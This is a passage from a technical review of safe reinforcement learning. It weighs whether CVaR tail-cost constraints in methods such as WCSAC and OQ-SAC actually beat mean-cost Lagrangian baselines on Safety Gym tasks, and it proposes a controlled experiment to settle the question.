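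The share of the reduction attributed to each change depends on which change is made first. If we lower α first and keep the Gaussian critic, the tail constraint accounts for 59% of the reduction on PointGoal1. This step also provides the table's best evidence that tail information has an effect, because CVaR fell by 37% while mean cost fell by only 8%. A uniformly more cautious policy would have lowered both by similar proportions.

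These tail figures look suspiciously close to the means, though. For the Gaussian critic at α = 0.5 on PointGoal1, the worse half of episodes had an average cost of 38.3, so the better half must have averaged 36.2. That is a very small difference for a task with a new layout in every episode. In StaticEnv, the worse half of plain SAC's episodes averaged about twice the mean cost in the 2021 results, but only 3% above the mean in these. One possible explanation is that each recorded cost was an average of several episodes. If so, the ranking of the methods may still be right, but a policy reported to meet its tail limit may have exceeded it.

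PPO-Lagrangian deserves more attention in these comparisons than it usually gets. On PointGoal1, it met the mean budget with a higher return than either quantile version, and its CVaR was 30.1. A slightly lower mean budget might have brought that down to 25, a reduction of about a sixth.

### Five mean-cost methods on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail further out, at α = 0.1, and tested every method the same way. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes with new layouts, using the policy's average action instead of sampling. They computed the CVaR separately for each training run and averaged the results, so the worst episodes could not all come from one bad run. The budget was 25. Besides the methods already described, they tested TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a trust region with a safety multiplier, and FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO.

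| Task | Method | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
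| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

Tail costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean cost within the budget while exceeding it in the tail, and it earned very little reward. In the other eight rows, the mean cost also exceeded the budget. Those rows show how far current methods are from safe navigation, but they are weak evidence on whether limiting the mean is the wrong goal, because the methods failed to limit it.

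Tetteh and Fleming then tried to reduce tail cost with four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with one seed each. Three of these appeared in earlier sections: the remaining budget as an input (4 runs), a mean-cost critic with a multiplier adjusted using the measured tail cost (12 runs), and a quantile critic with the same kind of multiplier (9 runs). The other 13 runs used feasibility gating, which trains a critic to predict the worst future violation and has the agent maximise reward only where that critic predicts it can stay safe.

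No measured policy was tail-safe. On PointGoal1, return fell towards zero as the penalty grew, while the CVaR of cost stayed above about 130. These policies had lower return and a higher CVaR than ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian. A robot that never moved would presumably have had a far lower cost, since it would rarely start inside a hazard. The low returns therefore suggest that training broke down under a heavy penalty, with both tail-aware and mean-cost critics, rather than that the policies became more cautious.

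Tetteh and Fleming's results might have been different with longer training. Their main runs lasted a million steps, while the quantile version of WCSAC that met its limits on PointGoal1 trained for 4.5 million. McCarthy and colleagues trained for 5 million steps on shorter episodes and got the CVaR at α = 0.25 close to budget with high reward. Both of these longer experiments used a larger α, which makes the constraint easier to satisfy, so their results don't contradict the failures at α = 0.1.

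### OQ-SAC on the velocity tasks

Tetteh and Fleming also adapted ORAC into their own agent, optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC (OQ-SAC). It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles. The policy's penalty averages the four highest, which corresponds to α = 0.25. The agent explores optimistically, as ORAC does, and replays costly transitions more often.

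Unlike WCSAC, OQ-SAC uses a fixed safety multiplier, which the researchers chose for each task. It was between 20 and 30 for the velocity tasks and between 0.06 and 0.15 for navigation. The budget plays no part in training, so OQ-SAC is a penalty method. This matters for any comparison with SAC-Lagrangian, which has to find a suitable penalty as it learns, while OQ-SAC starts with one. In a single-seed test on Ant, an adaptive multiplier ended with a return of −628, compared with an average of 2,656 over three seeds with a fixed one.

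The table shows return and CVaR at α = 0.1. Training lasted one million steps, except for OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah, which trained for 500,000. Each result is averaged over three seeds, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Gaussian WCSAC | OQ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,255 / 597 | 2,756 / 0 | 2,868 / 0 |
| Hopper | 1,164 / 97 | 1,016 / 180 | 877 / 1.0 |
| Ant | 2,909 / 6.1 | −683 / 4.5 | 2,656 / 0.9 |
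| Walker2d | 1,273 / 6.8 | 481 / 34 | 1,617 / 10.7 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in three of the four tasks. On Walker2d it was safe on four of five seeds, and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was safe on every seed on Ant and Walker2d. It failed on HalfCheetah and Hopper, where its mean costs were 308 and 70, so again the method had violated the mean constraint itself. Its CVaR on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 425 across seeds, which points to unstable training.

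Gaussian WCSAC was safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, although its return on Ant was far below zero. On Walker2d and Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian had a higher return and a lower cost tail than WCSAC. This is a weak test of WCSAC because Tetteh and Fleming replaced its adaptive multiplier with a fixed value of 5 in every task. WCSAC's failures on Walker2d and Hopper may reflect too small a penalty rather than a badly shaped tail.

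On the four navigation tasks (PointGoal2, PointButton1, CarButton1 and PointPush1), no method was tail-safe. OQ-SAC's CVaR ranged from 204 to 468 and was higher than SAC-Lagrangian's on three tasks. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's mean cost of 20 was within budget but its CVaR was 204, which is the pattern a tail-aware penalty should prevent.

### Does OQ-SAC need the tail?

An ablation by Tetteh and Fleming suggests that tail safety doesn't require penalizing the tail, at least on two of the velocity tasks. They made a mean-cost variant by averaging all 16 quantiles in the penalty instead of the top four. This variant was tail-safe on all three seeds in both HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, its return was 1,246 and its CVaR was 0.5, compared with 877 and 1.0 for the full algorithm, though returns varied widely between seeds. A variant that kept the tail penalty but dropped the optimistic exploration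 was also safe on every seed. They did not test a variant with both components removed.

The bound from the start of this section explains why the mean was enough. OQ-SAC's average costs on the four velocity tasks were 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.4. When a penalty removes nearly all cost, the cost distribution has little tail left for a distributional critic to model.

SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian were trained with mean budgets of 25, 10 and 5, and the policies were tested against the original tail limit of 25. On Hopper, both methods met the tail limit with a budget of 5, with returns of 1,000 and 1,319, each higher than OQ-SAC's average. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian met the limit with a budget of 10 but had a return of only 1,693, and PPO-Lagrangian did not meet it with any of the three budgets. These results come from one seed each, and the returns are for each method's best safe policy among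 the three budgets, so another seed could easily do worse.

OQ-SAC's mean-cost variant earned 2,948 on HalfCheetah with a CVaR of 0, so the shortfall there does not show that tail information was missing. The difference must come from something else, such as the fixed multiplier, the use of several critics, the replay of costly transitions or the exploration.

### When the tail can be controlled

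Tetteh and Fleming propose that an agent can control the tail of the cost distribution without losing reward when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes, an OQ-SAC policy stayed within budget every time on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of the time on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

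This describes the outcome well but nearly restates it, because a tail-safe policy with a high return must have many safe, rewarding episodes. To be a useful predictor, the proposal would need a way to tell before training whether such episodes are achievable. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern as an association, not as a necessary or sufficient condition.

They looked for the same pattern within one task by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed and keeping the multiplier at 0.06.

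| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

Apart from the run with two hazards, which earned no reward, the tail grew with the number of hazards. But no setting was safe, so the experiment did not capture a change from a controllable task to an uncontrollable one. Because the multiplier was fixed, the experiment also did not address the main question of whether a larger penalty could control the tail. With one hazard the CVaR was only 41, and a somewhat larger penalty might have brought it within budget with little loss of reward.

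The type of task remains confounded with the structure of its costs, as Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. At least one method controlled the tail in every velocity task, but none did in any navigation task. The two groups differ in many ways. A running robot controls its own speed directly and faces much the same conditions in each episode, whereas a navigating robot meets a new layout each time and has only limited sensors. Tail information should matter most where outcomes vary between episodes, so a distributional critic has the least to add in the velocity tasks, where the tail was controlled.

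### Other tests against WCSAC

Several other papers use WCSAC as a baseline, but few measure the tail of episodic cost. The comparisons with Safe Langevin SAC and Extreme Value Policy Optimization did not. Jiang and colleagues compared WCSAC with their state-augmentation method, which gives the policy the cost incurred so far. Over five runs, the two performed similarly in StaticEnv with a budget of 8, and state augmentation did slightly better in a simulated motorway merge. But they ran WCSAC at α = 0.9, where the CVaR can exceed the mean by at most 11%, so the experiment compares two ways of limiting something very close to the mean. They also report only expected cost.

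He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, gave every method the same base algorithm and small networks, and trained with five seeds. RCPO, a mean-cost method that subtracts a cost penalty from the reward, had a lower average cost than WCSAC (1.17 against 1.79) and fewer collisions (4% against 12%). With ten test routes per seed, the difference in collisions is only about four episodes. Every constrained method's average cost was far below the budget of 10. RCPO's average was 1.17, and given that average, its unmeasured CVaR at α = 0.1 cannot have been above 11.7.

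VIA, the method proposed by He and colleagues, uses a quantile critic and gives the policy a running cost allowance. It had the lowest collision rate, at 1.7%. Within VIA, constraining the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the worst 90% cut collisions from 12% to 1.7% and raised the success rate from 86% to 98%. (He and colleagues use α for the confidence level, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to 0.1 in this report.) They explain that avoiding danger also helps the policy finish the route in this task, because a collision ends the episode.

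VIA's multiplier makes that result less direct evidence for the tail constraint than it appears. The multiplier rises when mean cost plus the estimated VaR exceeds the budget. That sum is not the CVaR, and for a given VaR the rule amounts to a lower budget for mean cost. A smaller α raises the VaR and so lowers this implied budget, so the test changed the general level of caution as well as the tail level.

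*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) reports that WCSAC struggled, while a version of PPO with a CVaR constraint performed better than PPO-Lagrangian at lower cost in both test environments. Instead of using a distributional critic, this version applied the Gaussian CVaR formula at α = 0.5 to the costs of recent episodes, which adds about 0.8 standard deviations to their mean. Here too, the gain could come from accounting for the spread of costs or from aiming for a lower mean cost, and expected cost alone can't distinguish the two.

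Kim and Oh made an early attempt to allow for this. They ran their mean-cost baselines with limits of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 violations per step and reported the best result, but ran the CVaR methods only at 0.025. However, their CVaR figures came from the Gaussian formula.

If WCSAC's results came from its use of tail information, changing α should change its behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that WCSAC's costs hardly changed with α on four Safety Gym tasks. They attribute this to WCSAC averaging its risk estimate over many states, which can cancel the tail's effect, as in the earlier example with ten layouts.

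### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, tail information helps because it identifies dangerous actions whose average cost is acceptable. The clearest example is the guarded maze, where, with a guard in 10% of episodes, the risky short route has a slightly lower mean cost than the safe long one. Any mean budget low enough to rule out the short route also rules out the long one, so tightening the budget cannot make a mean-cost agent choose the long route. WCSAC found the long route in some runs and ORAC in most. The drop in CVaR at nearly constant mean cost on PointGoal1 also supports this reading, if those figures are sound.

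The other reading is that the gains come from added caution or better critic training. A CVaR is never lower than the mean, so constraining it instead of the mean tightens the budget even when the predicted tail is wrong. Quantile critics may also learn the mean better, as the comparison at α = 1 suggests. Most of the benchmark results fit this reading at least as well as the first.

Critics that predict mean cost can also underestimate it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared SAC-Lagrangian's predicted costs with the average discounted cost of 100 real episodes at points during training in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On two example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy broke its constraint. Part of the cause is that the policy drifts towards actions whose costs are underestimated, as it also does in WCSAC. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement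 Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* attributes the poor safety record of off-policy Lagrangian methods in general to underestimated cost.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, CAL, counters the underestimation by training several mean-cost critics and using their average prediction plus k standard deviations. If two critics predict 20 and 30 and k is 2, the policy's penalty is based on a cost of 35. The formula has the same form as Gaussian WCSAC's, but the standard deviation here measures how much the critics' predictions differ, not the spread of real costs. On the two tasks, this removed most of the underestimation and lowered costs without any information about the tail. Adding a quadratic penalty on cost then made training more stable and let Wu and colleagues reduce k to 0.5.

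WCSAC adds 1.76 standard deviations to its estimate of the mean cost. When that estimate is too low, the added term may make the policy safer by correcting the underestimate, and the improvement can be mistaken for control of the tail.

### An experiment that would separate them

A suitable experiment would train four agents that differ only in their cost critic and in the cost estimate that penalises the policy:

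- an ordinary mean-cost critic;
- a quantile critic, penalising its predicted mean;
- the same quantile critic, penalising its predicted CVaR at α = 0.1;
- the same quantile critic, penalising its mean plus a multiple of the disagreement between several copies.

All four agents would have the same number of critics, the same replay and exploration, and the same rule for updating the multiplier from the measured mean cost of recent episodes. The researchers would train each agent with several mean-cost budgets, such as 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, and plot its return against its measured episodic CVaR. Comparing returns at the same CVaR would remove the advantage an agent gets merely from being more cautious.

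The tasks should include some in which low mean cost and low tail cost require different behaviour, as in the maze, and a navigation task in which the ordinary agent trains long enough to meet its mean budget. Testing each policy on 1,000 episodes would put 100 episodes in each tail, and a separate set of episodes should be used to choose the budgets. Four agents, four budgets and ten seeds would require 160 training runs per task.

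If tail information helps, the CVaR agent will earn more reward than the other three at the same measured tail cost. If the gains come from better critic training, all three quantile agents will earn more than the ordinary agent, by similar amounts. If the four curves coincide, the earlier gains came from more cautious behavior, and lowering the mean-cost budget would have achieved them too.
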